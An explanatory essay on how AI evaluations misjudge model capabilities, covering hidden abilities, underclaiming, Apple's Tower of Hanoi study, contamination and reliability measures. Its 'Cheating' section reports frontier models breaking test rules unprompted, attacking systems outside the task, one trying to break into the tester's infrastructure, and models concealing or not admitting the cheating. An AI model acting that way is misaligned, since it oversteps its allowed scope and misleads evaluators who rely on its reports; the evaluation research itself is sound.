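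AISLE then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. Nobody had told the model what flaws the code contained, so it was unlikely to be repeating a known answer. After ten hours, hundreds of suspected flaws had survived the program's own review. The team checked the 30 to 40 that ranked highest and found several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another that had apparently been in the code for 26 years. The computing for the FreeBSD scan, a separate scan of OpenBSD, and all the comparisons between models cost less than $100 in total, not counting the time people spent checking the results.

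These scans give much better evidence than the first test did that cheap models can find real flaws, but they don't show that cheap models can match Mythos. Fort acknowledges that some of the flaws AISLE had found earlier by other means went undetected by every model, and the follow-up tests did not include the harder OpenBSD flaw.

### What Mythos added

The argument about small models mostly concerned finding flaws. Turning a flaw into a working attack, known as exploit development, is a separate skill. AISLE asked its models only to reason about attacks, not to build them.

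*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence on both skills. It combined about 15 tests, most of which measure exploit development, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

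Some people had already concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good. Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons used an older version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Newer, harder tests showed a clear difference.

The improvement in finding flaws is less certain. In May 2026, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations were searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Separating the two explanations would require running Mythos and an older model on the same code with equal budgets.

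Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggest a modest improvement. Mythos found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than earlier AI tools. But those tools had already searched curl thoroughly, and it is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos as good as elite security researchers. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious, which both save people time.

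The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

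In these runs Mythos was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so the score may be too low. But the simulation may have made Mythos look more capable than it would be in practice, because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, which involves industrial equipment. Epoch AI reports that the version released in April later completed it in three of ten attempts. If the first tests used the older version, as this suggests, the improvement came from new weights, and the original score did not underestimate the model tested.

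The evidence partly supports the sceptics. Older and cheaper models could find more flaws than a simple prompt revealed, especially when someone built a program to search every file. But the evidence does not support the claim that Mythos added nothing. Mythos still leads in building attacks on the harder tests, and no one has shown that a better scaffold would let the small models match it.

### What the famous cases can prove

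These cases are all known because someone found a hidden ability. Nobody counts the searches that found nothing, so the cases show that tests can miss large abilities, but not how often they do. For example, a list of five famous cases could result from 20 serious attempts, a success rate of 25%, or from 1,000, a rate of 0.5%.

A few of the studies report failures. Step-by-step prompting improved text-davinci-002's scores on eight of the 12 sets of problems that Kojima and colleagues tried, and it did almost nothing for the smallest models. In the later mathematical work that Anthropic describes, 30 of the 60 copies of Claude working on the problem tried to develop new ideas and could not, while two developed the key ones. But these counts come from projects that succeeded overall.

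Selection can also affect the examples within a study. AISLE tested its program on flaws that the company had already discovered in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The program reliably detected only a handful of them, and Fort presented the one with the most reliable results. Fort discloses this, but a reader who saw only the table would get too favourable a picture of the program.

Famous cases are also likely to involve answers that are easy to check. Anyone can verify the Jacobian counterexample in a few minutes, but if a model gave unusually good advice on military strategy, people might never recognize the ability, because it would be hard to tell skill from luck. An attacker who discovers a useful ability also has good reason to keep it secret. Both effects would make hidden abilities look rarer than they are.

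The average delay in these cases is also a poor guide to how long abilities usually stay hidden. If an ability of Claude Fable 5 takes five years to find, nobody can list it until 2031, so the cases known so far for recent models are necessarily the ones found quickly.

Researchers could get a better estimate by choosing old test results at random, rerunning the same models with the best methods now available, and publishing every result. If 60 such retests found no gap larger than 20 points, gaps of that size would probably affect fewer than 5% of the tests, because if the rate were 5% or more, 60 retests would find no such gap less than 5% of the time. Developers would need to keep the weights of old models available for these retests.

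## How observers turn a failed test into a belief that a model cannot do something

Even when a test result is accurate, people can read too much into it. A failed test shows that one model got certain questions wrong in a certain number of attempts under a certain setup. The claim "This model can't do arithmetic" extends the result to other questions, attempts and setups. "Language models can't do arithmetic" extends it to other models too, including future ones.

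Observers often give a model only a few attempts at a task. If it fails all ten of ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. After 25 straight failures, the rate could still be as high as 11%, which is enough to matter to anyone who can try repeatedly.

### Bowman's argument about underclaiming

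Bowman (2022), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, examined this habit among researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds and studies software for handling human language. In the late 2010s, researchers found that many celebrated systems were easy to fool, so the field learned to distrust claims of success. Some researchers then began to make negative claims that the evidence did not support, which Bowman calls underclaiming. Peer reviewers look for exaggerated success but can mistake exaggerated failure for modesty. Bowman concludes that researchers should demand the same evidence for negative claims as for positive ones, because false negative claims also do harm.

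Many of the examples involve old models. In 2017 Jia and Liang altered the passages in SQuAD, a reading test, in ways that fooled the best systems but not people. Later systems did much better on the altered passages.

| Test | ReasoNet (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| Altered, version 1 | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| Altered, version 2 | 50 | 72 | 77 |

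Errors on the altered tests fell by about half in two years. But in 2020, an award-winning paper by Linzen cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

Bowman took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, released in 2018. The median delay between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. This matters because newer models can do much better. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Good analysis takes time, so the delay can be reasonable, but readers end up comparing the successes of new models with the failures of old ones.

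Other papers turned a philosophical claim into a prediction about behaviour. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, if meaning is a relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition, but points out that it does not predict how well a system will translate or answer questions. Jang and Lukasiewicz cited Bender and Koller's argument to justify a new training technique, although a model trained that way would still learn only from text.

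Test design can also guarantee failure. To build an adversarial test, people write questions and keep the ones that a particular model gets wrong. That model therefore scores zero, and similar models will probably do badly too. Careful people often disagree about the right answers to these questions, so someone could even build a test on which a careful person scored zero. Some papers still cited low scores on adversarial tests as evidence that models lacked a general skill, such as handling negation.

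Bowman describes three kinds of harm. The field may waste effort on problems it has already solved, and lose the trust of funders and journalists. Researchers may also lose influence over systems already in use. Suppose a company screens job applications with a biased model. If its managers hear researchers say the model understands nothing, but see it doing useful work, they may ignore the same researchers' accurate warning about bias. Finally, people who think the technology barely works will not prepare for the effects of much better versions, some of which could be catastrophic. These are plausible predictions rather than measured effects, and the paper gives no case of a company that ignored a warning for this reason.

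Bowman suggests that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current models, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. The rule covers only failures because developers try to preserve a model's successes in the next version and remove its failures. An old success is therefore better evidence about new models than an old failure.

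The paper acknowledges that hype exists. One of its examples is a 2018 claim that machine translation had matched human translators, which later studies found to be badly overstated.

### Hype or academic incentives?

Bowman thinks researchers underclaim to counter hype. Critics accept most of the examples but think ordinary academic incentives explain them better. A researcher who has invented a method needs a problem for it to solve, and the method looks more valuable if existing systems look bad. Jang and Lukasiewicz's paper fits this pattern. It goes on to promote a new technique, which would be odd if its aim were to counter hype.

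Weak comparisons can serve the same purpose. A 2021 paper on Delphi, a model trained to make ethical judgements, compared its accuracy of about 91% with 52% for GPT-3. But GPT-3 had received no examples of the task. With a few examples in the prompt, it scored about 84%, so most of the apparent difference was an elicitation gap. Other mistakes may be due to carelessness, as when someone writing a review article copies an old description of the "state of the art" without checking its date.

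The incentive explanation also accounts for why researchers play down earlier work in fields with no hype to counter. It suggests a different remedy, too. Pointing out the harm might persuade researchers to stop underclaiming if they do it because they dislike hype, but if they do it to make their own work look better, reviewers will have to insist that they put as much effort into the old system as into the new one.

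### Demands that have nothing to do with the ability

Even a recent, repeated and honestly reported failure can be weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Developmental psychologists have long debated the same problem in children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Psychologists use the term "task demands" for difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is supposed to measure, and Hu and Frank apply the term to language models. They tested four abilities, each in a more and a less demanding way.

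| Ability | More demanding method | Less demanding method |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Problems with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next | Read off the model's probability for the right word |
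| Recognising grammatical sentences | Ask which of two sentences is better | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

For three of the abilities, they measured the difference between the methods in log odds. A model with accuracy p has log odds of ln(p/(1 − p)), and

demand gap = log odds with the easier method − log odds with the harder method

For example, a small model that scores 50% with the easier method and 20% with the harder one has a gap of 1.39 in log-odds. A large model that scores 90% and 80% has a gap of 0.81. For word prediction, the researchers compared the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

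Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The gap between results from the more and less demanding testing methods shrank as models grew, and the trend was statistically significant for every ability except resisting tempting answers, which the larger models often preferred. One family of models, Pythia, showed little change with size on most of the tests. Hu and Frank also tested a single model on digit patterns and word prediction at ten points in its training, and it showed both abilities earlier under the less demanding method.

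Guessing may explain part of the result. A model that guesses at random will sometimes pick the right answer from a list but will almost never write it unaided, so weak models would show a large gap between the two methods even if they had no hidden ability. But guessing cannot explain the grammar result, because random guesses score 50% with either method, or the word test result, because that test gave no list to guess from.

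These results mean that an ability can seem to appear suddenly in a larger model even though a smaller one already had some of it. The larger model may just be the first that can handle the demands of the test.

### Judging models by human standards

Millière and Rathkopf trace some mistaken conclusions about models to treating people as the standard. They build on the distinction between competence, the internal knowledge behind an ability, and performance, the behaviour an observer sees. Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons of people and machines in 2020. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because of anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that every failure shows a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight". In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences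 with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

The cause of a failure can also lie inside the model. Small networks trained to do modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, can learn a general method while they still hold memorised answers to the training problems. The memorised answers interfere with the general method and lower the score on new problems until further training removes them.

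Observers can't always tell which of a test's demands are unrelated to the ability being tested. Language models did well at analogies such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?", but worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run code. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet. The counting explanation can be tested, which matters because a sceptic could say that almost any failure can be excused this way. If counting is the obstacle, a model with a counting tool should do well on the shuffled version. If it still fails, the sceptic has the better case.

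Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for a separate mistake in judging successes, which is to assume that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from a person. A model with an unfamiliar method that works for all numbers can add, unlike a model that has memorised a table of sums and fails on any sum outside it.

### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

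In June 2025 a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which shows almost every step of this process. The team tested reasoning models on puzzles they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers and rearranging blocks.

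The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. For most puzzles, a model had to write out the full list of moves, and a program checked each one. The team took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size, and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens.

On small puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. As puzzles neared the size at which a reasoning model failed, the model began to use fewer tokens, although it had plenty left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

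#### Output limits

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that long Tower of Hanoi solutions might not fit in the models' output. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks need roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, which exceeds the output limit. An earlier draft had calculated that models would reach the limit at six or seven disks, because it assumed they repeated the whole list of moves after every move. Without that assumption, the limit cannot explain why most models failed before they reached nine disks.

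Lawsen then suggested that models were choosing to stop early. The essay *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* gives some evidence for this on larger puzzles. It describes a partial repeat of the experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given nine or more disks, said the full solution would be too long. The model gave the correct method and then an incorrect list of moves. Stopping early would also explain the fall in tokens.

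Shojaee and colleagues answered in a revised version. They removed puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed out that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, too early for the model to have run out of space.

Other researchers tested the objection about output length by asking for only part of the solution at a time. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a few moves, then continue from the new position in a fresh prompt. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let a model make each move with a tool and see the result, but this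 did not delay the failure either. So the objection is mostly wrong for puzzles of around eight disks.

#### Puzzles with no solution

The objection about River Crossing was much stronger. The Apple team had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that held three people, which mathematicians had already shown to be unsolvable. A model that correctly said these puzzles had no solution would have scored zero on them.

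Faulty questions like these distort the scores of strong models most. Suppose that 20% of a test's questions are impossible. They account for a third of the failures of a model that solves half of the sound questions, but 71% of the failures of a model that solves 90% of them. An observer who takes the stronger model's failures as limits of its ability will mostly be counting mistakes in the test.

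Shojaee and colleagues cut the puzzle to fewer than six pairs and replied that most of the models failed with just three, where the solution takes only 11 moves. This is a fair defence of the result for those models. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve the puzzle with three pairs, and also with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy, because it can be solved in 197 crossings by repeatedly sending two pairs across and one pair back. The hardest puzzle, with five pairs and a boat for three, has very few solutions. So a model's failure on a puzzle of one size does not show that it will fail on every larger one.

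#### Small errors or a collapse of reasoning?

The Tower of Hanoi failures were real, but they may not have been failures of reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors inside a model add up over a long, repetitive task until one of them produces a wrong token. Their formula for the chance of completing the whole task correctly is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

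Here c is the length of the task, r measures the size of the small errors, and q is roughly the number of ways the model could plausibly go wrong. Γ is the gamma function, an integral from zero to infinity, and γ is the same integral taken only up to γ's second argument. When q = 2, the formula reduces to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table uses this version with an illustrative value of r = 0.0001 and measures length in moves.

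| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | Over 99.9% |
| 6 | 63 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 14% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1% |

Although r is the same in every row, the score drops quickly because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. On a graph of score against number of disks, this would look like a collapse. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most results closely but failed completely on one task until they changed it to remove other effects.

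The Apple team tried to rule out a similar explanation by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes the randomness from its choice of tokens. The model still failed. But temperature zero doesn't remove errors in the model's internal calculations, which are the errors Raju and Netrapalli mean. The experiment also shows how much a claim of inability can depend on a setting. With eight disks, R1 scored zero at temperature zero and 18.2% with ordinary sampling.

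If small errors cause the failure, catching them should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER, which assigns each move to a separate agent, discards answers that show signs of trouble, and collects votes until one answer leads by a set margin. It solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

To see why voting is so effective, suppose each vote is independent, is right with probability p, and otherwise goes to the same wrong answer. If an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, the wrong answer wins with probability 1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^k). When p is 99%, a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, so the whole solution has only a 34% chance of being perfect. Requiring a lead of four raises that to about 99%. MAKER's scaffold divides up the task, so its success doesn't show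 that a model could write out the solution alone. But it does show that the failures Apple found were not a limit on what someone could build with such models.

#### What counts as reasoning

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. The models usually succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. Shojaee and colleagues think this misses the point. They compare it to a student wanting to use software in an integration exam, when the teacher already has the answers and wants to know what the student understands. They add that the models failed even when the prompt contained the method, so finding it was not the obstacle.

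The essay *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* replies that carrying out 1,023 moves by hand is a poor test of understanding. Its author would also write a program, and would probably make mistakes without one. The two sides disagree less about what the models did than about whether reasoning means finding a method or carrying it out reliably. The experiment supports the claim that these models could not reliably write out long solutions on their own, but not the claim that they could not reason. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so anyone who cites the result now should apply Bowman's rule and state how old they are.

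### From published claims to public beliefs

The broad claim spread widely. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, reports that more than 150,000 people read an earlier post about the study and that the Guardian published a version of it. Communications of the ACM's *a knockout blow for llms* argues that the results make it very unlikely that models like Claude or o3 will lead to human-level general intelligence. It concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but replies that people invented computers to do better.

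Weak replies spread too. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus complained that people were still sharing Lawsen's comment as a refutation, although it had begun as a joke and contained mathematical errors. His complaint was justified for the comment's argument about output limits. But Lawsen was right that some of the puzzles were unsolvable, and the Apple team removed them.

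Readership figures show how many people saw a claim, and Bowman's sample shows which models researchers chose to study, but neither measures what people believed. A direct study would describe tasks to people, ask them to predict how often a particular model would succeed at each, and then test the model on those tasks with careful elicitation. It could count both overestimates and underestimates, since the same person might overrate a model's translations and underrate its mathematics. Repeating the study with each new model would show how long people keep believing that models fail at a task after newer ones succeed at it.

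## When tests and observers overrate models

Tests can also make a model look better than it is, and people who use AI every day can misjudge how much it helps them. Sometimes a score exceeds the model's capability because the model saw the answers during training or cheated. Other scores are accurate but measure something less useful than it appears, such as passing an automatic check or succeeding once in many attempts.

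### Answers in the training data

Developers train models on text from across the internet, which includes many published test questions and their answers. A model that has seen a question may repeat the answer without being able to work it out, a problem that researchers call contamination. If a model remembers the answers to a share c of the questions and can solve a share a of the rest, then

score = c + (1 − c) · a

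A model that remembers some of a test's answers can score well above its real ability. If it can solve 40% of the questions and remembers the answers to a random 20% of them, its expected score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52%.

Testers can check for contamination by keeping some questions secret. Scale Labs, which helped release Humanity's Last Exam, holds back a private set for this purpose. If the model in the example scored 40% on private questions of equal difficulty, the 12-point difference would measure the inflation. Harder private questions would also produce a difference, so the two sets have to match closely in difficulty.

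Software tests are especially likely to overrate models. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks from real open-source projects, and the original repairs are public. In February 2026, OpenAI argued that contamination and faulty test design had limited the benchmark's value for measuring the best models' progress (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*).

A memorised answer can still be dangerous. A model that has memorised the recipe for a poison can give it to a novice, and that may be the ability the tester is checking for. Contamination misleads testers when they use the score to predict how the model will handle problems whose answers it has never seen.

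### Cheating

A model can also pass a test by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examines this in hacking tests. The model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system, and the rules limit what it may attack. AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks those rules or goes outside the task to reach the goal by a shortcut. All five models tested tried to cheat in some runs, although nobody had prompted them to.

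*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI detected cheating in 14.1% of runs by GPT-5.4, 12.6% by GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% by GPT-5.5, 9.1% by Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% by Claude Mythos Preview, with 475 runs per model. AISI used another language model to look for cheating in the full record of each run, and it treats the rates as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, and AISI thinks the details of their training matter more than capability.

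Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked computers outside the task or probed the test software for the answer. In one test, AISI accidentally set an impossible task. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

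These figures count attempts, so they do not show how far cheating raised any score. AISI reads the records by hand before publishing its capability results, and as far as it knows, no successful cheating has affected them. Without this check, a model that cheats successfully in 10% of its runs could score up to 10 points too high. But counting those runs as failures could make the score too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating.

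Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models did not consistently admit to it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the cheating too. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

Cheating can also show a different ability. A model that steals a flag from the scoring software has not solved the intended puzzle, but it has shown that it can break into that software. A safety tester should probably record both facts.

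### Tasks that are easy to grade

Test designers favour tasks that a program can grade, because human grading is slow and expensive. Real work often has requirements that the program doesn't check. SWE-bench Verified counts a repair as correct if the software then passes a set of automatic tests, but a project's maintainers also care whether the new code is readable and whether it breaks anything else.

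In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 repairs by AI agents. They decided whether they would accept each one, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so some rejections reflected the reviewers' inconsistency. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%.

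Even after this correction, the maintainers' approval rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, which a developer might fix quickly. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the original problem, faults that the automatic tests had missed.

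The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their code after a review, so METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. METR thinks better prompting and other elicitation could probably fix many of the problems. The automatic score made the submitted work look more useful than it was, but the maintainers' verdicts may understate what the agents could do with a second attempt. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better.

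Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular repair, and that such tests can be too strict for judging other solutions. Such rejections seem to have been rare in METR's sample. When the maintainers reviewed repairs that had failed the automatic tests on 27 problems, they found a valid repair for only one of the problems.

Research is harder to grade than software repairs. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects that the usual tests of research ability contain only narrow tasks with easily checked results. In the essay's two case studies, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the main question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without human help, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The essay concludes that agents cannot yet do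 open-ended AI research but calls the two cases early evidence.

### Right once and right every time

Reporting a model's best attempt can mislead people even when the success is genuine. Codex solved more than twice as many programming problems with 100 attempts at each as with one, so the higher score would mislead a user who planned to run it once. (Choosing the best of several noisy setups adds an error of its own.)

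Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure how consistently models get easy questions right. Google DeepMind released it in November 2026. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

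The main measure is called family pass⁴. To pass a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly on all four attempts, which means 16 correct answers. It is a much stricter version of pass@k, which requires only one success. If a model has the same probability p of answering each question correctly, and its attempts are independent, then for one question

pass⁴ = p⁴

and for a family

family pass⁴ = (p⁴)⁴ = p¹⁶

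With p = 97%, pass@4 is more than 99.99%, pass⁴ is about 89%, and family pass⁴ is about 61%.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. They averaged 85.8% on family pass⁴, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%, but all five scored 100% on the corresponding family measure that counts any success within four attempts. Across all 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, the difference between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The weaker models could often find the right answer but did not give it reliably.

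The top models' average of 85.8% is well above the 61% that the formula predicts for p = 97%, so their errors were concentrated in certain families. If about 3% of a model's answers are wrong and all the errors fall in 14% of the families, the model gets roughly one answer in five wrong in those families. A user whose work resembles those families would find the model much less reliable than its 97% average.

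Models would probably score higher on easy questions in general than they do on this exam. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if a failure would seem absurd. These criteria help the exam find weaknesses, but they are close to the adversarial test design that Bowman criticised. Anyone who cited the exam's result as the error rate on all simple questions would be underclaiming.

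Visual perception also accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped with it much less than with text. A model may therefore be more reliable at editing a contract than at counting the mugs in a photograph. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the questions private to reduce contamination, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

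### Developers' beliefs about their own speed

People can misjudge AI's usefulness even after many hours of using it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial by a team at METR. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

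The researchers calculated the percentage change in time as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The table compares that result with what people expected.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecasts | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecasts | −38% |
| Developers' forecasts | −24% |
| Developers' estimates afterwards | −20% |
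| Measured result | +19% |

On average, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80. They misjudged the effect of the AI even though they had some skill at estimating time. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes of the slowdown. The developers knew their projects very well, which left less for the AI to add, and the projects were large, with many unwritten requirements. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. The researchers caution that AI might still help on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better elicitation might have produced a speed-up, since the developers used relatively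 few tokens. The trial measured the value of AI tools as these developers used them, which can be much lower than the models' capability.

Newer tools seem to have changed the result. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with AI making no difference.

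But METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part.

If AI halves the time for 30 of 100 one-hour tasks and makes no difference to the other 70, it saves 15% overall. But if developers withhold 20 of the tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining 80 take 75 hours with AI, so the measured saving is only about 6%.

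METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models meaningfully speed up developers, although METR calls the data in its full update only very weak evidence for how much the speed-up has grown. The 2025 trial is therefore a poor guide to what AI tools can do now, but it is still good evidence that users' impressions can be wrong. METR is still cautious about developers' reports of very large speed-ups.

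### Systems that do not work

Overestimating AI can cause harm directly if people rely on it for work it cannot do. Raji, Kumar and colleagues argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that deployed AI systems often do not work, and that researchers, journalists and policymakers pay too little attention to this. Debates about whether a system is ethical often assume that it does its job. For example, an agency might debate whether software that looks for benefit fraud is fair without first checking whether the software can find fraud. People could then lose their income because of false accusations, even if the agency meant well.

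Raji and colleagues sorted such failures by cause. Some systems are meant to do impossible tasks, such as identifying criminals from their faces. Others fail because developers designed or built them badly, or because conditions changed after release. Companies also exaggerate or invent what their products can do. Regulators who ask whether a product works can use ordinary tools such as consumer protection and product liability law, without first settling which values an AI system should have.

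The paper is from 2022, so its cases cannot show how often the much more capable systems of late 2026 fail. But its argument applies to capable systems too, because harm can occur whenever people trust a system with more than it can reliably do, and a better model may encourage them to stop checking its work. A clinic that accepts every answer from a model that is 97% accurate could make more mistakes than one that carefully checks a model that is 80% accurate.

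Bowman warns that managers may stop listening to researchers who insist that AI does not work, and recommends specific claims instead. Such claims also serve Raji and colleagues' purpose. For example, "this model wrongly flags one honest applicant in 20" gives a manager a reason to act without denying what the model does well.

### Best case and typical reliability

Whether it is worse to underrate or overrate a model depends on how its successes and failures lead to harm. If one success is enough to cause harm, as when an attacker needs a single working exploit, the best the model can do matters most. If people depend on every answer, its typical reliability matters more. The table shows how far apart these two measures can be for the same model, assuming its attempts are independent.

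| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 20 | All 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | Practically zero |
| 50% | Over 99.99% | 0.0001% |
| 97% | Over 99.99% | 54% |
| 99.9% | Over 99.99% | 98% |

The model in the second row scores 50% on a test that allows one attempt per task. That score is accurate, but using it to judge the danger from an attacker with 20 attempts would greatly underrate the model, and relying on it for a job with 20 steps that nobody checks would greatly overrate the model.

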